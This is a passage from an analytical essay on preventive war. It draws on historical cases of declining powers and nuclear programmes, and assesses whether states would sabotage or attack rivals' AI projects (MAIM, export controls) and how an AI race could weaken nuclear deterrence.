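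Benjamin Fordham objects that Copeland chose periods that ended in crisis or war and left out peaceful ones, such as Anglo-American relations after 1896. He also thinks Copeland dismisses domestic politics too easily. The men who ran Japan in 1941 were in power partly because of assassinations, and many of them expected to lose but preferred probable defeat to giving up great-power status. Another reviewer, Patrick Shea, asks why Japan did not attack before the embargo if expectations were what mattered. A partial answer is that a state with no oil imports can still expect to get weaker as its reserves run down.

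Under power transition theory, this war would have been very unlikely, given the difference in size between the two economies. Copeland's original theory does not fit easily either, since it requires the attacker to be clearly superior when there are several great powers. Japan was hopelessly outmatched but attacked anyway, because it believed it was running out of time and hoped that one heavy blow would persuade the United States to leave it alone in Asia. Washington could have lifted the embargo, but each side wanted promises the other would not give. According to the roundtable, Copeland thinks the talks failed because Japan would not commit to leaving Russia alone.

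### The United States and two new nuclear powers

After 1945 the United States was by far the richest country in the world, but its nuclear monopoly could not last. Copeland argues that fear of long-term Soviet growth was already hardening American policy in the summer of 1945. After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, some officials wanted to go much further. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly called for a war to compel peace in August 1950. A few days later General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, told a newspaper that he could destroy Russia's five atomic bomb "nests" within a week. The government disowned Matthews's speech, and the Air Force suspended Anderson.

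Truman's advisers had already rejected preventive war in a major policy review, NSC-68, that April, both on moral grounds and because they doubted that it would work. The Harmon report, a 1949 military study, had examined a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry without forcing a surrender, and the Red Army might still overrun western Europe. By the time the United States had enough bombs for a more decisive attack, the Soviet Union had some too. Eisenhower thought seriously about the problem, as his 1953 letter about the cost of deterrence shows, but his administration formally rejected preventive war at the end of 1954.

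The United States also had an alternative that Japan lacked in 1941. It could afford to nearly triple the share of its economy spent on defence, and it did. A declining state with a small economy cannot do this, so American restraint does not show that a poorer follower would be equally patient.

The United States faced the same question about China a decade later. Documents described by the National Security Archive (2001) show that President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing China's nuclear facilities or sending paramilitary teams against them, and that American officials talked to Taiwan about military action. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help stop the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a joint attack in mind, but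 Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, take the discussions seriously.

A State Department study of October 1963 helped end American consideration of a preventive attack on China's nuclear program. According to the National Security Archive, the study concluded that a Chinese bomb would be useful mainly for deterring an attack on China. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) recounts the study's argument that even intercontinental missiles would not remove the basic imbalance between the two countries, so American policy did not need to change. Secretary of State Dean Rusk liked the study. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

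The bargaining logic explains this decision fairly well. American leaders disliked the coming shift but expected it to change little. American income per head was at least ten times China's, and China would need many years to build an arsenal that could threaten American cities. If forecasters had expected China to match the United States within five years, the debate might have ended differently.

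### Declining states that gave way

Declining great powers have often retrenched, meaning that they reduced their commitments to fit their means. In *Graceful Decline*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) examined 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power dropped in the economic rankings and did not quickly recover. Between 11 and 15 of these states retrenched, depending on how strictly one defines the term. The Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment* lists the usual methods, including passing burdens to allies, cutting military spending and avoiding disputes that might lead to fighting. MacDonald and Parent also find that the rate of decline helps explain how much a state retrenched.

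On the broader definition of retrenchment, six of the 15 states that retrenched regained their former rank, and none of the other three did. This is weak evidence that retrenchment helps, because if it made no difference and six of the 18 states were going to recover anyway, there would still be a 27 per cent chance that all six were among the 15 that retrenched. The more useful finding is that these states seldom tried to reverse their decline by fighting, although none of them faced anything like a tenfold shift within a decade.

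Britain's retreat before the United States is the most famous example, and British leaders understood what was happening. In 1902 the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, wrote that America was bound to forge ahead. He regretted that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War, when it could still have reduced American power to a manageable level. By then Britain had accepted American demands in a dispute over Venezuela's border and had agreed to let the United States build and fortify a canal in Central America. It soon brought most of its warships home from the Americas.

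Power transition theorists explain the peace between Britain and the United States by saying that the Americans were satisfied with the order Britain had built. That is plausible, but Levy notes that scholars have no agreed measure of satisfaction and rarely include it in tests of the theory. Without an agreed measure, they can easily call a rising state satisfied because it did not fight. Chan adds that relations had been tense during the Civil War, and that by 1895 Germany was a greater threat to Britain than the United States was.

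In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy argues more generally that the motive for preventive war depends on how fast and how far a state expects to fall behind, and on how likely it thinks a later war is. Salisbury expected Britain to fall far behind the United States but did not expect an American attack. German leaders in 1914, by contrast, thought that war with Russia was coming sooner or later.

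The Soviet Union is the only great power to have collapsed with a full nuclear arsenal. Some of its leaders saw its economic weakness early. In 1983 the chief of the general staff, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, told an American visitor that the Soviet Union could not catch up in modern weapons without an economic revolution, which might require a political one. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power two years later, chose to retreat, announcing a cut of 500,000 troops in 1988 and letting the communist governments of eastern Europe fall in 1989.

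The arsenal probably made this easier, since no enemy could invade the Soviet Union while it was weak. The Federalist's *The Case for Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment Post Trump* (2019) reports a similar finding by the political scientist Joshua Shifrinson, that rising states prey less on a declining state that can still do them serious harm. Trade may have helped too. According to Responsible Statecraft, Copeland thinks the lifting of American sanctions played a crucial role in Gorbachev's efforts to end the Cold War. If so, the Soviet Union expected better access to the world economy as it declined, whereas Japan in 1941 had just lost its access.

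The years before Gorbachev are less reassuring. A 1990 report by an American presidential advisory board, declassified in 2015, describes a KGB computer model that scored Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Its operators considered the Soviet Union safe from attack at 60 per cent or more. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. At 40, the KGB and the armed forces were to warn the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security, and one source claimed that a Soviet preemptive attack would follow within weeks. That claim rests on secret intelligence, and nobody can know whether the leaders would have acted on the score. Still, Soviet officials evidently treated relative decline as a sign that an American attack was becoming more likely. A different leader might have put the nuclear forces on alert in response to the same scores.

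### How much so few cases can show

The peaceful outcomes since 1945 are weaker evidence than they seem. Only two nuclear-armed great powers have declined greatly relative to a nuclear-armed rival: the Soviet Union relative to the United States, and the United States relative to China. Neither started a war over it. But even if such declines led to war half the time, there would be a one-in-four chance that both would end peacefully. The two declines also differ greatly, because the Soviet state was falling apart while the United States kept growing and remained richer per head than China.

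The record before 1945 is much longer, but it may no longer apply. Levy counts three great-power wars in the twentieth century and arguably none since 1945, the longest such peace in 500 years. If wars had continued at the earlier rate of three in 45 years, the chance of having none in the 81 years since 1945 would be less than one in 200. The rate has probably fallen, and nuclear weapons are the most obvious possible cause.

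The political scientist Bear Braumoeller was more sceptical. He found that the present period of relative peace could easily be due to chance, according to Ohio State University's Mershon Center. He studied all wars and how deadly they became, not only wars between great powers, so the two results do not contradict each other. His work does suggest there is little reason to expect a great-power war to stay small.

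Wohlforth (2014), in *Hegemonic decline and hegemonic war revisited*, notes that most scholars long ago stopped looking for a simple link between the distribution of power and war. The cases support that caution, since governments in Berlin, Tokyo, Washington, London and Moscow all feared decline, but only two of the five went to war. Both already expected a conflict, saw a deadline a few years away and hoped that a quick victory would change their prospects.

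No historical case matches the speed of the shift that AI might produce. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large and rapid economic shifts as exceedingly rare. The fastest peacetime shift between great powers in the earlier table was Russia's collapse in the 1990s. Western governments were lending Russia money at the time, so the case is a poor guide to how a functioning state would respond to a rival deliberately trying to leave it behind.

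## Whether states would attack to stop a rival's AI lead

A government that feared a rival would use AI to leave it behind would have to act on a forecast, because no great power's economy has ever pulled ahead of its rivals at the speed that Davidson and Sytsma describe. Its attack could range from hacking the rival's laboratories to bombing its data centres. Great powers routinely hack each other, but bombing the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state.

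### What leaders would have to believe

In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask when AGI might lead one state to attack another. Their framework has four variables: the expected power shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and how inevitable a later conflict seems. That conflict could be a war, or it could consist only of the demands a rival makes once it is stronger, as in Fearon's model. The table applies these variables to AI.

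| Variable | Attack is more likely if leaders expect | Attack is less likely if leaders expect |
|---|---|---|
| Power shift | A large, fast and lasting lead | AI to spread slowly enough for them to catch up |
| Effectiveness | A few strikes to stop the rival for years | The rival to rebuild quickly or work from many protected sites |
| Cost | Little or no retaliation | Escalation to general war |
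| Later conflict | A stronger rival to attack or coerce them | A tolerable peace with a stronger rival |

The pressure to attack would be greatest if leaders believed that AGI would bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expected the change to be fast and the first state to reach AGI to keep its lead. They would also have to believe that force could prevent a rival's lead without starting a general war that ruined them anyway.

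Few leaders seem to believe all of this. Mazarr finds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Karl Mueller, also of RAND, suggests in a collection by Kreps and colleagues that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to copy it and put it to better use. In that case, attacking American laboratories would destroy what China hoped to copy. President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, but a leader can say that without expecting a rival with superintelligence to defeat their country in a war.

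Burdette and Demelash considered three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in all of them. They thought an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI was more likely than one to prevent a monopoly, and kept this finding in a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. This is plausible because a state that already had AGI would know what it could do, and might have better weapons and defences for an attack, whereas a follower would have to risk war over something nobody had yet built. However, the United States let its nuclear monopoly lapse without attacking.

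If beliefs matter this much, warning governments about AI could itself be dangerous. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma in his newsletter *Import AI 430*, since officials who understand how powerful AI might become may also be more willing to use force. Keeping them ignorant would not be safe either, because they might then learn of AI's potential suddenly, during a crisis.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

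Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that sabotage is much more likely than Burdette and Demelash do, and that governments can use the threat of it to keep the peace. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If any state made a bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every state would know this, none would try. The argument has five premises:

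1. A rival's sole possession of superintelligence would be intolerable.
2. Other states can see progress towards it in time to act.
3. Sabotage works.
4. The threat of sabotage is credible enough to make a state hold back.
5. Escalation stays limited.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage already deters states from seeking AI dominance. Its main example of a project that would justify sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. It also recommends that governments make this deterrence more stable by agreeing on what would provoke sabotage and by keeping their AI projects vulnerable to it.

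### Whether a monopoly would be intolerable

The first premise depends on how far ahead the leader could get. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that China was only about six months behind when they wrote in 2025, and that it could very likely steal an American model. They also think nuclear forces could probably survive whatever the leader built.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Davidson's formula supports this if AI capacity doubles every couple of months, but not if it takes a year to double. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a state running a recursion might lose control of its AI, which would alarm even its allies. This would give states a reason for sabotage even if they doubted that AI could bring world domination. But the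 same risk applies to the saboteur's own research, so a state that was racing ahead itself could not give this reason convincingly.

Mazarr doubts that superintelligence will arrive in a sudden leap. He expects it to emerge through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others. He also expects many of its benefits to take years, because scientists must still test discoveries and factories must still make products. A rival would then face a series of limited disadvantages, none of which would be worth a war.

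A state that could dominate its rivals might choose not to. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the leader would lose trade in a confrontation and divert resources from its own growth. But China could not rely on this restraint, because the United States could break any earlier promise once it was dominant. As a partial solution to this commitment problem, Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and train it to block the creation of any AI without the same rule. China would need a way to verify that the AI had this rule and would keep following it, and the United States might not want to constrain itself.

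Delaney thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.

### Whether rivals could see it coming

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis considers the scheme's main flaw to be its lack of a clear trigger. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that has long warned about superhuman AI.) Laboratories automate their research gradually, so no single step obviously justifies an attack. A model that gets better at programming will usually get better at AI research too, whether or not its developers intended it. Developers also often improve a model considerably after its main training. They cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence agency would know even less than they do.

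Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, leaving time to respond. They also think a vague threat can deter. The United States has never said exactly how severe a cyberattack on its power grid must be to provoke military retaliation, and no rival has tried to find out. But a power grid failure would be obvious to everyone, whereas a recursion could begin inside a laboratory with no visible change outside it.

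Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could give only a wide range for how much progress had sped up. A spy agency would have to make a similar estimate without cooperation, about a rival laboratory that might be trying to deceive it.

Even fairly good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival has begun a recursion. Its analysts would raise the alarm 80 per cent of the time if there were one and 20 per cent of the time if there weren't. After an alarm, the chance of a recursion would be only about 31 per cent, so if the government attacked on every alarm, more than two-thirds of its attacks would hit projects that had not begun one.

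Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to attack when its rival reaches a certain point if it needs inspections to know when that has happened. It could threaten to attack something else unless the rival let inspectors in, but that would be much closer to ordinary blackmail.

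Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in her essay for the RAND collection that the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She concludes that a faster and more open race might be safer. However, a faster race may be hard to keep open, because racing gives each side more to hide.

### Whether sabotage would work

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay AI development but not to stop it. Developers track their models closely during training and could go back to an earlier saved version if something went wrong. Stuxnet, a cyberattack on an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the simulations Abecassis has seen, people playing the American and Chinese governments regularly sabotage each other's projects, and both sides carry on more slowly.

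*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argued that neither country could physically attack hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects depend on a few enormous data centres, which are hard to put underground because of their size and heat. They also think that laboratories are still poorly protected against spies, and that a powerful state could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. Their reply seems right for now, but a government that expected attacks would have reason to spread its computing capacity over more sites, even if that made it less efficient.

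A delay could be worth more to a close follower than Abecassis allows. If China were seven months behind and sabotage set the United States back by six, the gap would shrink to one month, too little for a US monopoly to be a serious threat. Russia, which has no comparable AI industry, would gain only time. But if the United States set China back by six months in return, the gap would go back to seven.

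*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game and finds a similar result, in which both sides sabotage each other. The possibility of preemptive strikes makes this outcome less stable. Adding shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or loss of control, gives the players some reason to cooperate.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

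A state that expects sabotage may race anyway. Rehman and his co-authors observed that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well try. Let winning the race be worth *V*, let the project cost *k*, and let *s* be the chance that sabotage stops it. If the state could get *w* by not racing, it does better to race when

(1 − *s*)*V* − *k* > *w*

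Suppose winning is worth 100 to a state and its project costs 10. If the state gets nothing for holding back, the threat of sabotage deters it only if the chance that sabotage would succeed is above 90 per cent. If it could instead join a slower, shared effort worth 40, a chance above 50 per cent would be enough.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply, in effect, that these numbers would change. A state that feared sabotage would have to spend heavily on protection, which would raise *k*. Small early attacks would show it that its rivals were serious, which would raise its estimate of *s*. Negotiations would give it something to gain by holding back, which would raise *w*. They add that sabotage would be useful even against a state that could not be deterred, because it would slow the project and reveal the state's intentions. The formula suggests that what a state is offered for holding back matters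 at least as much as the threat of sabotage, and that MAIM would work poorly between governments that could not agree on anything.

It is also doubtful that a state would carry out the threat against a nuclear power. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration said in 2018 that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to some risk of nuclear war. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues note that a state might also be able to block the attack if it reached superintelligence before its rivals struck.

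Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, or even on knowing who carried out an attack, because a state would sabotage a project out of fear of the project itself and could do so secretly. Secrecy protects the attacker from punishment, but it also makes the attack a poor signal. A laboratory whose training run failed for no clear reason might not know that anyone had objected, let alone what it should stop doing.

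### Whether escalation would stay limited

Rehman and his co-authors feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other's laboratories so anxiously that it would misread what it saw. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic that kept the Cold War peaceful. The superpowers were fairly safe because neither could destroy the other's means of retaliation, whereas MAIM requires each side's AI projects to stay easy to destroy.

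The comparison between data centres and vulnerable missiles is only partly fair. Schelling worried about vulnerable missiles because a state that was about to lose them would have to fire them immediately. A state that lost a data centre would still have its nuclear weapons and could take time to decide what to do next. The danger would grow if its armed forces came to depend on the same data centres, because the state could then mistake an attack on its AI research for the start of a larger war.

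Hendrycks and Khoja say their critics are really objecting to the race for superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack with or without MAIM. Russia, for example, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on a ladder of responses that starts with mild and covert ones, so that a rival has a chance to back down before anyone uses missiles.

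They are probably right that the temptation would exist anyway, but their advice on protecting data centres would still make a difference. They warn that a state that hardened its projects too much would appear to be preparing a bid for dominance. Burdette and Demelash instead recommend dispersing and hardening data centres so that they would not be worth attacking. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience. Strong protection would defeat most cheap sabotage, which should prevent many attacks, but it would leave a desperate rival with only violent options.

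Delaney estimates probabilities for a shorter version of the argument. If China expected to lose nearly all its power, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If it did, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Combined with his 70 per cent estimate that China would expect such a loss, these figures imply about a 25 per cent chance of the whole sequence. They also imply a 42 per cent chance of a delay of at least six months, whether or not the United States backed down.

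These are one researcher's guesses. They need not contradict Burdette and Demelash's view that war is unlikely, because Delaney includes cyberattacks and covert sabotage, which states already use against each other and which seldom lead to war. A great power might well hack a rival's AI laboratory without seriously considering bombing it.

### Racing and the fear it creates

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and states care most about their own survival, as the usual case for racing assumes, then a rival about to lose the race has strong reason to attack. If superintelligence would not give such an advantage, states have much less reason to race.

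Katzke and Futerman think the two sides face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other did too. For example, mutual restraint might be worth 4 to each side, racing alone 3, racing together 2, and holding back while the other races 0. With these values, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that its rival will. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, racing would be the best choice whatever the rival did. Katzke and Futerman conclude that cooperation is achievable, provided each side can check what the other is doing.

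The argument is strong against a government that believes in a decisive advantage and assumes its rival does not share that belief. It is weaker if their beliefs do differ. If the United States expected superintelligence to be decisive but China thought it was just another useful technology, China would not attack, and the United States could at least race without risking war. A state might also want a lead that was useful but too small to provoke anyone.

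*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, predicts that politicians with no experience of superintelligence will tend to dismiss it as science fiction. That disbelief makes preventive war less likely but may also make politicians careless about losing control of AI. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

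They allow for exceptions. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a state might take a similar risk if its rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. But President Kennedy had photographs of the missile sites and could demand that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. He also chose a naval blockade over the air strikes some of his advisers wanted. A president with only a disputed estimate of how fast a foreign laboratory was improving its software would find it harder to justify a blockade or air strikes.

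### What strikes on nuclear programmes achieved

States have several times attacked a rival's nuclear programme to stop the rival from becoming stronger. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later argued that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret weapons programme. That programme lasted until the Gulf War of 1991.

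Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck three sites on 22 June. The Pentagon estimated in July that the attacks had set Iran back by up to two years. Before the war, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the level needed for a weapon, and international inspectors could not confirm afterwards where it was. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on a larger scale in February 2026, so the 2025 strikes had evidently not settled the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme.

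Hendrycks and Khoja think the Iranian case is a better model for MAIM than nuclear deterrence, because under MAIM, too, a state would attack a project before it is finished. The Iranian case is a poor precedent for a policy meant to keep the peace. Still, a two-year delay would matter far more in AI than in a nuclear programme, since China has usually been only months behind the United States. But a developer could keep copies of a model in many places, and these are even easier to hide than uranium.

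The most important difference is that neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. In 1969, during a border conflict, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear facilities. By then China had tested several bombs, though it had few ways to deliver them. The Soviet Union never attacked, and the United States also decided against preventive attacks on the Soviet Union and China.

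Nuclear-armed states sometimes attack each other. India and Pakistan fired missiles and drones at each other's military bases in May 2025 and agreed to a ceasefire after four days. Both governments could stop fairly easily because each could claim to have made its point. A state trying to prevent a rival from developing superintelligence could not stop there, because it would have to attack again whenever the rival rebuilt.

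### Why growth offers no moment to strike

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, warns in the RAND collection that a state might also attack to prevent AI from changing the balance of power through a "massive gap in economic growth rates". He calls this a preemptive war, though in Levy's terms it would be preventive.

Brundage argues that the usual reasons for expecting restraint are weaker for AI. During the Cold War, the superpowers had decades to reach a shared understanding of nuclear deterrence, establish communication between their armed forces and agree on measures to reduce suspicion. Rivals' relative positions in AI could change within weeks or months. Commercial and military rivalry would also encourage each side to assume the worst about the other's progress and intentions.

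The argument that states would attack is more convincing for a sudden gain in military capability than for faster economic growth. Suppose the leader's growth rate rose from 3 per cent a year to 10 per cent. After two years its economy would be only about 14 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been, and economists might still disagree about whether AI was responsible. China's economy grew at roughly 10 per cent a year for a decade, and no state attacked it to stop that growth.

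A follower might be able to cripple an AI project that depended on a few data centres, but by the time the gap was obvious, the leader's AI and robots would be running thousands of factories, too many to cripple in the same way. The best time to attack would therefore be before the leader's growth accelerated, when the follower had the least evidence that it would. In Krainin's model, a declining state fights at the start of a long decline because it knows what is coming. A real government would know much less and could always find a reason to wait.

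### Chip controls as prevention

States can try to hold back a rival's economy without attacking it, and the United States already does. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making machines to China since October 2022. A few weeks earlier, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. That motive is preventive in Levy's sense, because it concerns what China might be able to do later. When Abecassis asks why states are not already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI, he mentions export controls as the one existing exception.

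In late 2026 the United States closed a large gap in the controls, which had let Chinese companies use Nvidia chips in data centres outside China without importing them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that Moonshot, a Chinese AI laboratory, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it entirely loses access to chips abroad. If that is right, the rule could delay each release by about as much as Delaney would require for sabotage to count as successful.

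Export controls avoid several of the problems with MAIM. A government can impose them long before it is sure that AI will be decisive, tighten them gradually, and lift them if it was wrong. They don't require states to agree on what counts as a recursion, and they don't kill anyone. They also fit Burdette and Demelash's finding that the leading state may be more ready to act than the one behind, since the United States controls most of the supply of advanced chips.

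American export controls on chips may persuade China that the United States means to keep it weak, which would make a later conflict seem harder to avoid. The American oil embargo had that effect on Japan in 1941. But Japan was steadily running down its oil reserves, while the chips China already has will keep working for years, and China expects to make more of its own. Its leaders therefore have more reason to wait than Japan's did, unless they come to think AI will settle the balance of power before Chinese factories can catch up.

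If China wanted to use force to stop an American AI lead, Taiwan would be an easier target than the United States. Most of the world's advanced chips are made there, and a war or blockade could cut off America's supply without an attack on American soil. Rendall and his co-authors think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, and Delaney expects that once that war began, attacks on data centres in America would seem less outlandish. China would lose chips too, but American export controls already deny it most of the best ones, so it has less to lose than it once did.

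## How a widening gap can weaken deterrence without an attack

A state that is falling behind a rival and decides not to attack still has to protect its nuclear forces. If it thinks the rival may soon be able to find its launchers or stop its missiles, it will look for ways to keep its ability to retaliate. Some of these are fairly safe, but others make it more likely that a false alarm or misunderstanding will start a nuclear war neither side wants.

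### How a follower could protect its arsenal

The follower has five main options, and none of them protects against every part of a disarming attack.

| Response | Against an attack on the weapons | Against an attack on leaders and communications | Against missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More warheads and launchers | Helps if the leader misses some by chance | No help | Helps |
| Dispersal | Helps if the leader cannot track what moves | No help | Little help |
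| Launch on warning | Helps if the warning comes in time | Helps if leaders can give the order in time | Helps, because more missiles arrive together |
| Delegated or automated launch | Little help | Helps | No help |
| New means of delivery | Depends on how easy they are to find | No help | Helps |

In the earlier example, a leader with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 targets had a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. With 400 targets, that chance falls to about 2 per cent. But this assumes that each strike succeeds or fails independently of the others. If a new sensor revealed every submarine, a follower with twice as many submarines would lose twice as many. Building more weapons adds little risk of accident, but the leader may see it as preparation for a first strike and build more too.

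Dispersal means sending more submarines to sea or driving mobile launchers out of their bases. It is quick, but weapons on the move have more accidents. In the 1960s the United States kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. One collided with a tanker aircraft over Spain in 1966, and another crashed in Greenland in 1968. Both accidents scattered plutonium, and the United States ended the flights after the second. Dispersal during a crisis also looks like preparation for war, and it gives the leading state a reason to strike before the launchers have left their bases.

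A state that launches on warning fires its missiles after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. This lets the follower retaliate even with missiles in silos, whose locations the leader knows. Launch on warning fails if the follower does not see the attack coming, for example because the leader has hacked its warning system. It also leaves very little time to decide, since a missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents.

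The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes how, in 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov ignored a false satellite warning of an American attack. It warns that AI could make such errors harder to catch, because analysts cannot easily trace how a model reached a conclusion and may have less time to check it. Even small risks add up. If a serious false alarm occurred every two years and each had a 1 per cent chance of causing a launch, the chance of an accidental launch over 20 years would be about 10 per cent. If having less time to check doubled the risk from each alarm, the 20-year chance would be about 18 per cent.

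A follower that expects an attack to kill its leaders can let commanders launch on their own authority, which means more people could start a nuclear war by mistake. Or it can automate part of the decision, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter, which leaves fewer people able to stop a war. Perry World House (2026) notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an AI that decides to launch by itself, though they have not formally renounced one. A frightened follower might still be tempted to use such a system. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less control over them.

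New delivery systems, such as Russia's Poseidon torpedo, can bypass missile defences. In 2021 China tested a glider that travelled around the world before returning to Chinese territory. Such a weapon could approach the United States from the south, avoiding radars that face north. Evading radar would also help in a surprise attack, so the leading power would have less warning and a new reason to fear one.

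### Why suspicion is enough

A follower would take these steps even if it only suspected that the leader could disarm it. Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, regardless of what it can actually do.

Suppose a follower expects launch on warning to add two percentage points to the chance of an accidental nuclear war over the next decade. It considers such a war about as bad as a disarming attack, and it is confident that launch on warning would deter such an attack. It should adopt launch on warning if it thinks the chance of a disarming attack in that decade is otherwise above 2 per cent. The leader would also suffer from an accident but has no say in the decision.

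The leader would find it hard to remove even a small suspicion that it could find the follower's submarines. To prove that it could not, it would have to reveal how good its sensors were, which would help the submarines hide. A denial without proof would do little to reassure the follower, because the leader would also deny having this ability if it had it.

### Whether AGI should arrive sooner

Sarah Kreps considers the years before AGI the most dangerous because of this kind of uncertainty, so she prefers a faster, more open race. Her argument starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe because they cannot tell whether its intentions are defensive. AI makes this worse because progress in software is harder for a rival to see than missiles. Kreps compares the years before AGI to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet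 Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

She calls a race open if governments can see enough of each other's test results and computing capacity to follow progress. She expects AGI, once it arrives, to help governments forecast how a rival would react to actions such as a blockade. Rivals whose forecasts roughly agreed would be less likely to misread each other. She acknowledges that AI errors could cause escalation, and wants armed forces to test the systems early and agree on how to handle failures.

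The main objection is that a faster arrival leaves less time to adapt. A follower with ten years' notice can build quieter submarines, but one with a few months' notice can do little more than disperse its weapons and put them on higher alert. Miles Brundage adds that competition already encourages AI companies to rush. Some used to hold models back for many months before release, but now they typically describe outside testing that lasts days or weeks.

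If each year of uncertainty carried a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war, shortening the uncertainty from 20 years to five would cut the total risk from 33 per cent to 10 per cent. But if the faster economic shift raised the yearly risk to 8 per cent, those five years would be about as dangerous as the 20 slower ones. Nobody knows how much the yearly risk would rise.

Kreps's historical example also partly weakens her argument. The Cuban missile crisis came 17 years after the first atomic bombs, when both sides had large numbers of them, so the technology's arrival had not ended the uncertainty. Her case seems to rest more on openness than on speed, but even with complete openness about AI models, a follower would not know whether the leader could find its submarines.

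### China's build-up and its causes

China's nuclear expansion is the most important current case of a state changing its forces while facing a stronger arsenal. Around 2000, China had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States. In 2021, analysts found roughly 300 new Chinese missile silos in satellite images. According to Perry World House, China carried out its third missile test in the Pacific in July 2026, after tests in the 1980s and 2024.

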